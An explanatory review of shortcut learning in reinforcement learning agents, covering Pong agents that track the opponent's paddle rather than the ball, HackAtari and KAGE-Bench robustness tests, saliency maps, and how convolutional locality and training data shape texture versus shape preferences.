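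A screen with a missing paddle is also unlike anything the agents saw in training, so a second version of the test is more informative. The opponent stays visible but freezes after returning the ball, and moves again only once the agent has hit the ball. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) tested agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They averaged 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 against the frozen opponent. Agents trained against the frozen opponent from the start reached 18.1, so the same network can learn to play without relying on the opponent's movement as a cue.

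The SCoBots were easy to correct. Agents retrained without the opponent in their list of objects averaged 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play against the invisible opponent.

### Is the paddle easier, or just useful?

The paddle is in some ways easier than the ball for an agent to detect from pixels. It is 16 pixels tall, or about six after the image is shrunk to the usual 84 by 84, whereas the ball shrinks to one or two pixels. The paddle also stays in one column, so the network only needs to find its height, while the ball can be anywhere. But the ball stands out more from the brown background, because it is nearly white and the paddle is a lighter brown. Neither study measured how well the two positions can be decoded from an untrained network's activations, or tested whether changing the size of either object changed what the agents relied on.

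The SCoBots also relied on the opponent's paddle, which makes an explanation based on perception less convincing. These agents receive the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle as numbers in a list, so size and contrast can't matter, and the distance to the ball is as simple to compute as the distance to the opponent.

The SCoBots paper suggests instead that the agents preferred the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes it less reliable. If so, their preference was reasonable and isn't evidence of simplicity bias. But the SCoBots got their object positions from the game's memory, not the displayed image, so it is unclear how much the flicker affected them.

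The correlation gives a rough idea of how much an agent loses by ignoring the ball. If σ is the standard deviation of the ball's height and r is the correlation, then the typical error in predicting the ball's height from the paddle is

σ√(1 − r²).

If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels that a paddle can cover, σ is about 45 pixels and the typical error is about 4. The agent's paddle extends 8 pixels above and below its centre, so an agent that copied its opponent would usually hit the ball. But winning a point generally requires hitting the ball with the last three pixels at either end of the paddle, and an error of 4 pixels is too large for that. The ball should therefore be a slightly better guide than the opponent, although an agent might reduce the error by learning to correct for the opponent's delay.

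This advantage doesn't show up in the scores. The SCoBots that could see the opponent averaged 17.2 and those that couldn't averaged 17.5, a difference well within the variation between runs. The two features in Pong are therefore about equally predictive. Pong doesn't support the strong claim, and it could support the weak one only if someone showed that the paddle was easier to use.

The reward may also have influenced which feature the agent used. Points are rare at the start of training, and an agent playing at random needed about 2,230 steps on average to see a reward. When the researchers added a reward for keeping level with the ball, an untrained agent made a winning shot about every 820 steps. Agents trained with the added reward did not rely on the opponent. The two features were the same as before, so their relative ease alone can't determine which one an agent uses.

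A more direct test would be to freeze the opponent for a small share of the points during training and increase that share until the agents switch to relying on the ball. Repeating this with a larger ball would show whether the share needed depends on how easy the ball is to detect.

### Why saliency maps misled observers

Researchers had studied Pong agents for years before they discovered this reliance on the paddle. One of their main tools was the saliency map, also called an importance map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small region at a time. If u(I) is the list of raw scores that the network gives to the possible actions for image I, and I′ is the same image with one region blurred, the saliency of that region is

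S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

or half the sum of the squared changes in the scores.

Their Pong agent beat the computer more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the computer could not return. As the ball approached, the map showed little except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". After the agent hit the winning shot, the map centred on the ball, although neither paddle could now affect the result. The researchers concluded that the agent was not robust and had learned a precise series of actions that worked against this predictable opponent.

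In the later SCoBots study, an agent trained with DQN, an older algorithm than PPO, could not return the ball when the opponent was hidden, even though its map marked the ball and both paddles. Maps for PPO agents marked the same objects. A person would watch these objects too, so the maps had seemed more reassuring than earlier ones about the agents' reasons for playing as they did.

The maps may have been accurate, because they show which regions matter to the network but not how it uses them. An agent might use the opponent's paddle to decide where to go and the ball to decide when to move. A map would mark both, and it would also mark both for an agent that tracked the ball and watched its opponent for an opening.

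Redundant features can cause the opposite error. If the ball and the opponent's paddle carry the same information, blurring one may barely change the output, because the network can still use the other. Greydanus and colleagues' agent also had a memory, and their method blurred only the current frame. The memory could have held the ball's position from earlier frames, so the ball's absence from the map is weak evidence that the agent was not using it.

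Saliency maps are more dependable when one region contains information found nowhere else. Greydanus and colleagues tested this by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen to show the action an expert agent was most likely to take. They trained some networks to copy the expert with these hints and others with random hints. The two groups played equally well and looked the same while playing, but the maps showed that only the first group depended on the hints.

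The maps also helped people somewhat. The researchers asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the agent trained with random hints rose from 35.5 per cent to 58.1 per cent after they saw the maps. The hints were easy to read and almost perfectly predictive, so the agents' use of them doesn't show that agents choose easy features over more predictive ones.

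Ordinary games can contain accidental hints of this kind. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, by Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), describes agents that rely on parts of the image that correlate with progress in the training levels but have no effect on how the game works. Saliency maps for an agent playing Sonic the Hedgehog highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds. Both change as the player advances, so an agent could use them to recognise where it is in a familiar level, but they would mislead it in a new one. The maps make this plausible, but changing the timer or the clouds and watching what the agent does would be a more convincing test.

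### Simplified Atari games

HackAtari supports such tests on many games. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so the toolkit changes a game by overwriting values in the running game's memory. To freeze the opponent's paddle in Pong, for example, it keeps resetting the paddle to its earlier position while the ball is heading towards the agent.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used HackAtari to test agents on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the ordinary versions, and most had trained for 200 million frames. Earlier studies had often made games harder, so a drop in score could simply mean that the new task was too difficult. Blüml and colleagues mostly chose variations that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. They argue that if people do as well or better on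 a variation and agents do worse, the agents must have relied on shortcuts.

Human participants played 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each participant practised the ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in two places and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, so 128 is probably the right number for the results.

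People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. The table compares people with two kinds of agent on seven of the variations. IMPALA is an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game running in parallel.

| Game and change | PPO: before → after | IMPALA: before → after | People: before → after |
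|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
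| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

IMPALA coped best among the agents that learned from pixels, but its performance still dropped by more than 50 per cent in 10 of the 15 games. The researchers calculate the change in performance as

C = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M and M′ are the player's scores before and after the change, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. In Pong, where random play scores −20.6 in both versions, this gives −86 per cent for DQN, which went from 19 to −15. It gives −10 per cent for IMPALA and +55 per cent for people.

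These percentages can be misleading. The people's 55 per cent improvement in Pong was an increase of 3 points, and the confidence intervals for their two scores overlapped heavily. Against the frozen opponent, DQN scored only about 3 points less than people did, even after its collapse. The published scores also suggest that one of IMPALA's ten large drops was in Bowling, although its score there rose from 45 to 62. Random play improved by more, from 63 to 90, so the formula gives a drop.

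More generally, some of people's improvement may have come from practice, because everyone played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, and no group played the ordinary game twice. An example of the instructions, for Freeway, also included advance notice that all the cars would be stopped. The agents received no such notice and did not keep learning during the test. Practice could explain the small gains, but probably not the largest, such as the fivefold increase in Kangaroo.

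### When a lower score is not evidence of a shortcut

Even a drop to zero can be hard to interpret. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more points. When the variation removes the monkeys, an agent that has learned only to punch them scores zero, whichever visual features it used to find them.

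The earlier HackAtari study also trained PPO agents directly on the variations. These agents scored 0 as well in Kangaroo without dangers and in Donkey Kong without barrels. They never reached the distant reward by chance, so they had nothing to learn from. This exploration failure is enough to explain their scores, without assuming a preference for easy features. In Pong, agents trained on the variation did very well, so the algorithm could learn the missing skill.

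In Breakout, turning all the blocks red did not hurt PPO's score, which was 391 before and 413 after, but turning the paddle and ball red reduced it to 4. This is good evidence that the agent depended on how the paddle or ball looked. But their colour had never varied in training, so the agent had no reason to learn that a differently coloured ball was still a ball, and its network may have failed to detect the red one. Such a failure to handle unfamiliar input wouldn't show that the agent had used an easy feature instead of a better one.

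The Space Invaders result is harder to explain with a single feature. Moving the shields by 3 pixels reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, while PPO's fell by less than a fifth. DQN may have memorised routines that depended on the shields' exact position. Greydanus and colleagues suspected something similar of their Pong agent.

IMPALA's result in Pong suggests that learning from pixels doesn't inevitably lead to dependence on the opponent. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's way of collecting data and updating the policy may help. The network may also matter, but the paper is inconsistent about which agents used a more complex one. The main text says that only IMPALA did, while the appendix says that PPO used an encoder of the same style. IMPALA was also weaker in the ordinary game, scoring 9 while most of the others scored 18 or more.

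The researchers also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of raw images. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, as expected, since several of them never received the colours. Gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance in most cases. SCoBots were the most robust, with drops of less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. In Pong with the frozen opponent, two kinds of agent that saw only masks of the objects still scored 12, compared with −15 for ordinary PPO.

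However, giving an agent the right objects doesn't determine how it uses them. When all the cars in Freeway stopped, one object-based agent's crossings rose from 30 to 41, while another's fell from 31 to 0. The second agent presumably still had the cars' positions but had learned a way of crossing that depended on their movement.

### Changing only the appearance

Many HackAtari variations change what happens in the game as well as what the agent sees. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) changes only the game's appearance. The agent runs and jumps through a simple platform game and earns reward for moving further right. It succeeds if it covers a set distance before time runs out. It sees one 128-by-128-pixel colour image at a time and learns with PPO and a convolutional network.

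Since the rules and rewards stay the same, a change in appearance can affect the agent only by changing its actions. The researchers express this with an "induced state policy",

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s).

Here, s is the true state of the game, o is an image, and a is an action. O_ξ(o | s) is the probability that the game draws state s as image o under the visual settings ξ, and π(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it sees that image. The agent's loss of return after a visual change provably equals the difference in return, in the same underlying game, between the policies induced by the visual settings before and after the change.

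They tested 34 pairs of training and test settings, with ten training runs for each pair. The two settings in a pair differed in only one category, such as the background or the agent's appearance. The table shows the average success rates and the relative drops in success rate and distance travelled.

| What changed | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Fall in success | Fall in distance |
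|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Colour of the layout | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent's appearance | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2.4% |

The agents generally kept moving to the right but no longer got far enough, so a small fall in distance could hide a large fall in success. The true gaps may be larger, because the researchers recorded the best test result at any point during training. The ranking of the six categories is less certain. The researchers chose the pairs after a trial run to include both mild and severe failures, and the layout category contains only one pair.

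The background results are a strong reason not to treat every drop in performance as evidence of a shortcut. When agents trained on a plain black background were tested on random noise, their success rate fell by 98.9 per cent, and on plain purple it fell by 92.2 per cent. The black background was the same in every training image, so it could not have helped the agents predict when to run or jump. They had never needed to separate the game from any other background, and the new pixels probably disrupted the network's other computations.

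More varied training images largely removed the problem. Agents trained with a single background picture lost only 9.6 per cent of their success when another picture replaced it, and those trained with three pictures lost nothing. Replacing the pictures should have done more harm if the agents had been using them to work out their position.

The results for distracting objects show more clearly which features the agents used. In one test, the agent was a teal circle, and adding seven identical circles reduced success by 92.0 per cent. Adding various other characters made no difference to an agent that appeared as a skeleton. These results suggest that agents located themselves by their appearance, which had always identified them in training.

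Changing the agent's own appearance gives a rough comparison of shape and colour. Turning the teal circle pink reduced success by 14.1 per cent, while replacing it with a teal line reduced success by 30.0 per cent, and a pink line by 31.3 per cent. These agents seem to have relied more on shape than on colour, like most agents in Brown and Young's mazes. But a line also differs from a circle in size, and another pair of colours could have given a different result.

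### Recognition and decision

An agent can fail in a changed game because its encoder no longer provides the information it needs, or because the policy has that information and acts on it badly. To separate the two, let J* be the best possible return in the changed game, J_E the best return that any policy could get from the output of the agent's existing encoder, and J the return that the agent actually gets. The total loss is then

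J* − J = (J* − J_E) + (J_E − J).

The first part is recognition regret and the second is decision regret. Researchers could estimate both by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the rest of the network in the changed game.

In Pong, for example, PPO agents trained against the frozen opponent scored 18.1 and those trained on the ordinary game scored −12.6, a gap of 30.7 points. Suppose that retraining everything except the encoder raised the second group's score to 15. Recognition regret would be about 3.1 points and decision regret about 27.6, so the encoder would still be supplying most of the necessary information about the ball. If the score stayed near −12, the encoder would be the main problem.

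Neither the Atari studies nor KAGE-Bench included this experiment, but some of their results suggest whether the regret came from recognition or decision. When the opponent was invisible, the SCoBots' list still contained the ball's exact position, which was the information they needed, so their loss was almost entirely decision regret. The failures with a red ball in Breakout and with filters in KAGE-Bench look more like recognition regret. KAGE-Bench's theorem can't confirm this, because the induced policy combines the encoder and the decision in one step.

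In the test with seven identical circles, the problem may lie with neither. If a single image doesn't show which circle is the agent, no policy that sees one image at a time can always act correctly. J* is then lower, so comparing the agent's score with its score in the original game exaggerates its mistakes.

Simplicity bias could also produce high recognition regret. An encoder trained with a helpful opponent might never learn to represent the ball accurately, because the opponent's paddle gave the agent enough information to play. The failure would then be in the encoder, but the cause would be the agent's original choice of feature. Alternatively, the policy might ignore a ball that the encoder represents well. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks can retain information about features they don't use.

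Knowing where the failure lies therefore doesn't explain why the agent came to rely on one feature. Finding out would take an experiment like the one Hermann and colleagues ran on classifiers, which varied the availability of features while keeping their predictiveness fixed. In Pong, researchers could train agents with balls and paddles of different sizes, then freeze the opponent.

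## How a preference for local patterns changes the features used

How easily an agent can use the ball or the paddle in Pong depends partly on how its encoder connects to the image, which the designer decides before training. Most game-playing agents use convolutional encoders, which build in the assumptions of locality and weight sharing. Locality means that each unit takes its input from only a small patch of the layer below. Weight sharing means that units at different positions apply the same weights, called a filter, so the network detects the same pattern everywhere. The two assumptions usually come together, but a network can have one without the other, and they favour different features.

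### The standard Atari network

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the layers of the network that most Atari research copied from DQN. The network takes the last four frames as input, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The layer sizes determine how many weights each layer has and how much of the image affects each unit.

| Layer | Filters | Output | Weights | Area each unit sees |
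|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32, each 8 × 8, in steps of 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,192 | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Second convolution | 64, each 4 × 4, in steps of 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,768 | 20 × 20 pixels |
| Third convolution | 64, each 3 × 3, in steps of 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,864 | 36 × 36 pixels |
| Fully connected | None | 512 | 1,605,632 | Whole image |

A final layer turns the 512 numbers into one value for each possible action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes code for the same layers.

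Each filter in the first layer covers 8 by 8 pixels in each of the four frames, so it has 256 weights, and the layer's 32 filters have 8,192 in total. If each of the layer's 12,800 outputs had a separate weight for each of the 28,224 input numbers, the layer would need about 361 million weights. Locality alone would reduce this to about 3.3 million, because each output would use only 256 inputs. Weight sharing reduces it by another factor of 400, to 8,192, because all 20 by 20 positions use the same filters.

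Units in later layers cover more of the image. A unit in the second layer combines four neighbouring first-layer positions in each direction. Their patches start 4 pixels apart, so together they span 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels. The second layer's patches start 8 pixels apart, so a unit in the third layer spans 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels in each direction, or 18 per cent of the image's area. If two objects are further apart than that, the network can relate them only in the fully connected layer, which has neither locality nor weight sharing and contains about 95 per cent of the network's weights.

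### Which features become cheap

Small patterns are easy for this network to learn. A ball or a bullet fits inside a single first-layer filter, and *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) points out that small filters suit the small groups of pixels that make up objects in early video games. Weight sharing also reduces the number of examples the network needs. If an object is equally likely to appear at any of the 400 positions, a shared filter can learn from every appearance, while a unit with its own weights can learn only from the 1 in 400, on average, that falls in its patch. In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples, so weight sharing makes these patterns simpler.

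Location is also easy to learn, even though a filter responds the same way wherever its pattern appears. The fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 49 positions in the last convolutional map, so it can learn to respond to something in the top right corner. A network that averages over all positions before its final layers, as ResNet-50 does, loses most of the information about location.

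Some relations between distant objects are easier to compute than others. In Pong, the two paddles are on opposite sides of the screen, so no convolutional unit's receptive field covers both. A unit in the fully connected layer can still compare their heights easily, by adding the evidence for one paddle's row and subtracting the evidence for the other's, because each paddle stays in its own column. In an idealised 7 by 7 map, reading the height of the opponent's paddle takes 7 weights, while reading the ball's height takes 49, because the ball can be in any column. This may make the paddle easier to use than the ball when learning from pixels, although the SCoBots copied the paddle without having to find it in an image.

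Telling whether a key matches a door is much harder when both can be anywhere. Two objects can occupy different cells of the map in 49 × 48 = 2,352 ways, and the fully connected layer doesn't automatically transfer what it learns about one arrangement to the others. An outline wider than 36 pixels poses a similar problem, because no convolutional unit's receptive field covers all of it.

Shape is therefore not always hard to detect. A 16-pixel cross in a maze fits inside the patch that one second-layer unit of the Atari network would cover, so its whole outline is a local pattern. This is consistent with Brown and Young's finding that shape usually outweighed colour in their agents, although their network was different. In a photograph, an object can fill most of the picture, so a network has to combine distant parts to detect the outline, while it can detect the texture from any small patch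 of the object.

The size of an object also affects how much of the image carries each feature. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that texture covers an object's whole area, while its shape is contained in its edges. Halving the width of a square divides its area by four but its perimeter only by two, so shrinking an object should favour shape. The researchers tested this by resizing the objects in cue-conflict images and present the result as confirmation. (They call the correlation between size and texture preference negative, which would mean the opposite, so this is probably a slip.)

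Preprocessing can matter more than a preference for local patterns. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the standard Atari setup, which keeps only the brightness of each pixel. A common formula for brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. With this formula, full red (255) and a medium green (130) both come out at about 76, so an agent cannot tell the two colors apart, however predictive the difference is.

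### Indirect evidence from agents

The most direct test of locality would be to train agents on the same cue-conflict game with and without it. Applying one fixed random rearrangement of the pixels to every image would remove locality without changing the network. The images would contain the same information, and every feature would be as predictive as before, but the pixels of an object's outline would be scattered and no longer fall together under a small filter. A fully connected network could serve as a control because the order of the pixels makes no difference to it. If locality makes shape easier to use, the convolutional agents should rely on shape less after the rearrangement, while the fully connected agents should not change. The experiments below address narrower questions, so they provide only indirect evidence of which features locality leads an agent to use.

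Liang and colleagues investigated how much of DQN's success came from assumptions built into its network. They built similar assumptions into linear agents, which can only weigh a fixed list of features. The basic features recorded which of 128 colours appeared in each tile of a 16 by 14 grid covering the screen. An earlier extension added pairs of colours in particular tiles. Liang and colleagues instead recorded the offset between two colours, such as yellow three tiles below red, wherever the pair appeared. Together with the basic features, this gave about 6.9 million yes-or-no features.

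The agents with offsets averaged 4.9 points in Pong, compared with −19.2 for the best of four earlier feature sets, which included the fixed pairs. In Freeway, the average rose from 16.4 to 31.0. Some of the gain in Pong may come from tuning, because Pong was one of nine games Liang and colleagues used to choose their training settings, and the earlier researchers had not tuned theirs on it. But the new features also did better than all four earlier sets in 41 of 53 games.

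This is good evidence that a built-in assumption can make a hard feature easy. However, the assumption that helped resembles weight sharing more than locality, because the offsets could span the entire screen. The experiment also measured only scores, and a score of 4.9 doesn't show whether the Pong agents used "the opponent's colour is level with mine" or "the ball's colour is level with mine", since both were now single features.

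### When similar things stop looking alike

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments that hid visual information in a game while leaving its rules and layout unchanged. The player has to collect a key and reach a door, climbing ladders between platforms and avoiding enemies and spikes. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal. The researchers then tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes, because the full game was too hard for it.

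| What the version changed | People's average time | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | Baseline |
| Objects became plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | No significant difference |
| Objects had misleading appearances | 6.1 minutes | Not tested |
| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 minutes | No significant difference |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | No significant difference |
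| In addition, every platform and ladder looked different | 7.6 minutes | Nearly twice as many actions |
| All the visual clues above were hidden | 20 minutes | Not tested |

People relied heavily on what they already knew. In the original game, nearly all of them went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. The agent had never learned that spikes are dangerous or that keys open doors, so replacing the pictures of these objects did not hurt its performance.

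The agent in Dubey and colleagues' experiments slowed down when each platform and ladder looked different from others of its kind. They believe the cause was the agent's convolutional network, which builds in the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. Weight sharing makes this plausible. If all ladders look the same, filters that learn to detect one ladder will detect the rest. If every ladder has a different texture, the network may need to learn to recognise each separately. A fully connected network would have to do that anyway, so the change should slow it down much less.

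They did not run that comparison, and the way the agent explored could also explain the result. Its curiosity-based algorithm rewarded it for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. With more textures to learn, the agent may have spent longer investigating places that didn't help it finish the game. The results are also averages over five successful training runs, so they don't show whether some versions caused more runs to fail. Even if the explanation is right, the experiment measured how quickly the agent learned, not which of two features it preferred.

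*Human-level but not human-like*, by Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, found that an agent learned a static game faster when it received only its own location and no image. If the layout never changes, the location is enough to determine the best action, while an agent that sees the screen must first learn to extract what it needs from thousands of pixels. People also solved a game that showed only their character's location much faster than one that showed a screen on which their usual visual assumptions were useless.

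The agent's result shows that the same useful information can be much easier to learn from in one form than in another. It doesn't show that an agent given both forms would ignore the image, because the agent never had both. The result also depends on the layout staying fixed. If the key and the door moved between levels, an agent that knew only its own location could not tell where to go.

### Transformers in place of convolution

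A transformer keeps weight sharing but drops most of the locality. It might divide an 84 by 84 image into 49 patches of 12 by 12 pixels. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on the patches' contents. The network uses the same learned rule for every pair of patches. It can therefore compare a key with a door in its first layer, wherever they are, and what it learns from one arrangement can help with the other 2,351 arrangements.

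Some locality remains because the pixels within a patch enter the network together. Making each pixel its own patch would remove this grouping, but a single frame would then have 7,056 patches, and attention would operate on about 50 million ordered pairs. Such a network would have no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, but it could still learn this from the data.

In theory, a transformer should make distant relations easier to learn relative to local patterns. Comparing the scores of transformer and convolutional agents can't establish whether this changes the features they use. Two agents could earn the same score in Pong even if one followed the opponent's paddle and the other the ball, much as SCoBots trained with and without sight of the opponent scored about the same. A transformer agent that scored lower might use the same features as a convolutional one but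 need more experience to learn them, because it starts with fewer assumptions. Training both kinds of agent on ordinary Pong and then testing them with the opponent frozen would be more informative than comparing their scores in the ordinary game.

### Is texture bias built in or learned?

Image classifiers offer more evidence on the effect of architecture. They can mistake a cat with elephant skin for an elephant, as one would expect from networks that favour local patterns. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that suitable training images could make the same kind of network rely more on shape, so architecture alone doesn't determine the preference.

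Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two influences. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images by shape alone or by texture alone. Some images showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, where the large letter was the "shape" and the small one was the "texture". Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large letter than the small one. The best possible accuracy was the same on both tasks, so this is a fair comparison of how easy the two features were to learn, at least for letters.

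They then trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on the images whose shape and texture conflict. The table gives ResNet-50's shape bias as a percentage. The distortion rows are cumulative, and the comparison with attention used a separate baseline.

| Change to the network or its training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Convolution | 23.2% |
| Attention in place of convolution | 20.2% |
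| Standard training with random crops | 19.5% |
| Central crops instead of random ones | 28.4% |
| Random crops with colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% |
| Random crops also kept at least 64% of the image | 48.7% |
| Stronger distortions and three times as much training | 62.2% |

Changing the training images had much more effect than replacing convolution. A standard random crop may keep as little as 8 per cent of a photograph, which often cuts off much of the object's outline and makes shape less reliable. Colour distortion, blur and noise make texture less reliable. The networks may therefore have relied on texture because it was more predictive in training, rather than because it was easier to use. However, blur also makes fine texture harder to extract, so the distortions changed how easy texture was to use as well as how predictive it was. They also reduced accuracy on ordinary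 ImageNet photographs, which was 71.1 per cent for the network with a shape bias of 62.2 per cent, down from 76.6 per cent.

The attention network had no convolution but was still local, because each attention operation covered only a window of 7 by 7 positions. The result therefore suggests that convolution isn't necessary for texture bias, but not that locality is irrelevant. Architecture made a larger difference elsewhere in the study. With the same random crops, AlexNet had a shape bias of 28.2 per cent, while VGG16, a deeper convolutional network, had one of 11.2 per cent.

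The convolutional layers of the texture-biased networks still contained information about shape. A linear readout from those layers in AlexNet identified shape 77.9 per cent of the time and texture 65.6 per cent. In ResNet-50, a readout identified shape 66.2 per cent of the time before the network averaged over positions, and less often afterwards. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggest that the later, classifying layers remove information about shape. If so, an encoder with a locality prior can provide information about shape even when the full network classifies mostly by texture.

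Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues instead that texture bias comes from the architecture and that more data won't remove it. He trained networks on 28 by 28 pixel images in which squares always had a striped texture and circles a dotted one. Size and position varied at random, so neither could serve as a shortcut. When he swapped the textures, the convolutional network classified the images by texture and its accuracy collapsed. Shape and texture had both been perfect predictors in training, so the result supports the weak claim if texture was easier to extract. The statistics of natural photographs can't explain the result.

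It is less clear that convolution explains the preference for texture. Kayyam also trained a transformer and a fully connected network, which has no locality prior, and reports that accuracy was consistently higher with texture alone than with shape alone. If the fully connected network also preferred texture, the images or the training must be at least part of the cause. The texture-only test also filled the whole picture with texture, giving the network more of it than any object had in training. This could make texture look easier to use than it was.

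Researchers can also change the preference for texture without changing locality. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) kept only the strongest 10 or 20 per cent of responses in a layer and set the rest to zero. This gave convolutional networks at least as much shape bias as leading vision transformers, without any training for that purpose. Kayyam found a similar shift on his squares and circles, but not on textured images of digits and clothing. Locality may therefore contribute to a preference for texture without determining its strength.

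Comparisons of existing vision transformers and convolutional networks disagree partly because they measure different things. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found more shape bias in a vision transformer than in traditional convolutional networks. But across all mistakes, including those that matched neither the shape nor the texture, ResNet's were more like people's. Pajot (2025), in *Which Neural Networks best model human*, compared which shapes networks and people treat as similar. The number of training images mattered most, and the architecture had little influence.

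The broadest comparison does not clearly support either explanation. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss newspaper report, describes a study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues in *iScience*. They compared more than 200 networks, which differed in design and training, with people, using 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes, some showed a texture such as fur without an outline, and others were filled with small copies of an object, which preserved its details but removed the large outline.

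None of the networks matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and people outperformed them whenever the silhouette was the only cue to the object's identity. The range of networks makes it unlikely that one unusual architecture or dataset caused the weakness. But a network could fail on silhouettes, which are unlike most training photographs, and still use outlines in ordinary images. Separating the effect of locality from that of training data would require varying one while holding the other fixed, which is generally not possible in a survey of existing networks.

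## Object masks, attention and stronger simplicity biases in agents

Designers can stop an agent from using the background by deleting it before the image reaches the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) does this in Atari games with a method called OCCAM. An object detector puts a box around each object, and OCCAM blacks out everything outside the boxes. A convolutional network learns from the masked images with PPO.

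The four versions of OCCAM differ in what they leave inside the boxes. Object masks keep the original pixels, while binary masks fill every box with white. Class masks give each kind of object its own shade. Planes put each kind of object in a separate black-and-white image. The researchers compared these agents with one that saw ordinary greyscale images and one that received a list of object properties, much as SCoBots do. They trained each agent three times on the unmodified games and tested it on HackAtari variations.

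| Game and change | Greyscale | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | List of properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: players change colour | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Riverraid: new set of colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
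| Amidar: enemies look like pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |
| Pong: opponent freezes | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |
| Pong: opponent invisible | Not reported | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → −21 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
| Riverraid: river becomes straight | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
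| Ms. Pac-Man: second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |

The masked agents withstood most colour changes. For binary masks and planes this is almost guaranteed, because a recoloured object produces the same white box, so it isn't evidence that these agents learned to prefer position to colour. Object masks preserve colour, and the agents that used them lost part of their score in Boxing and Breakout. Planes may have failed in Amidar because the detector put the pigs in a different plane from the enemies they replaced.

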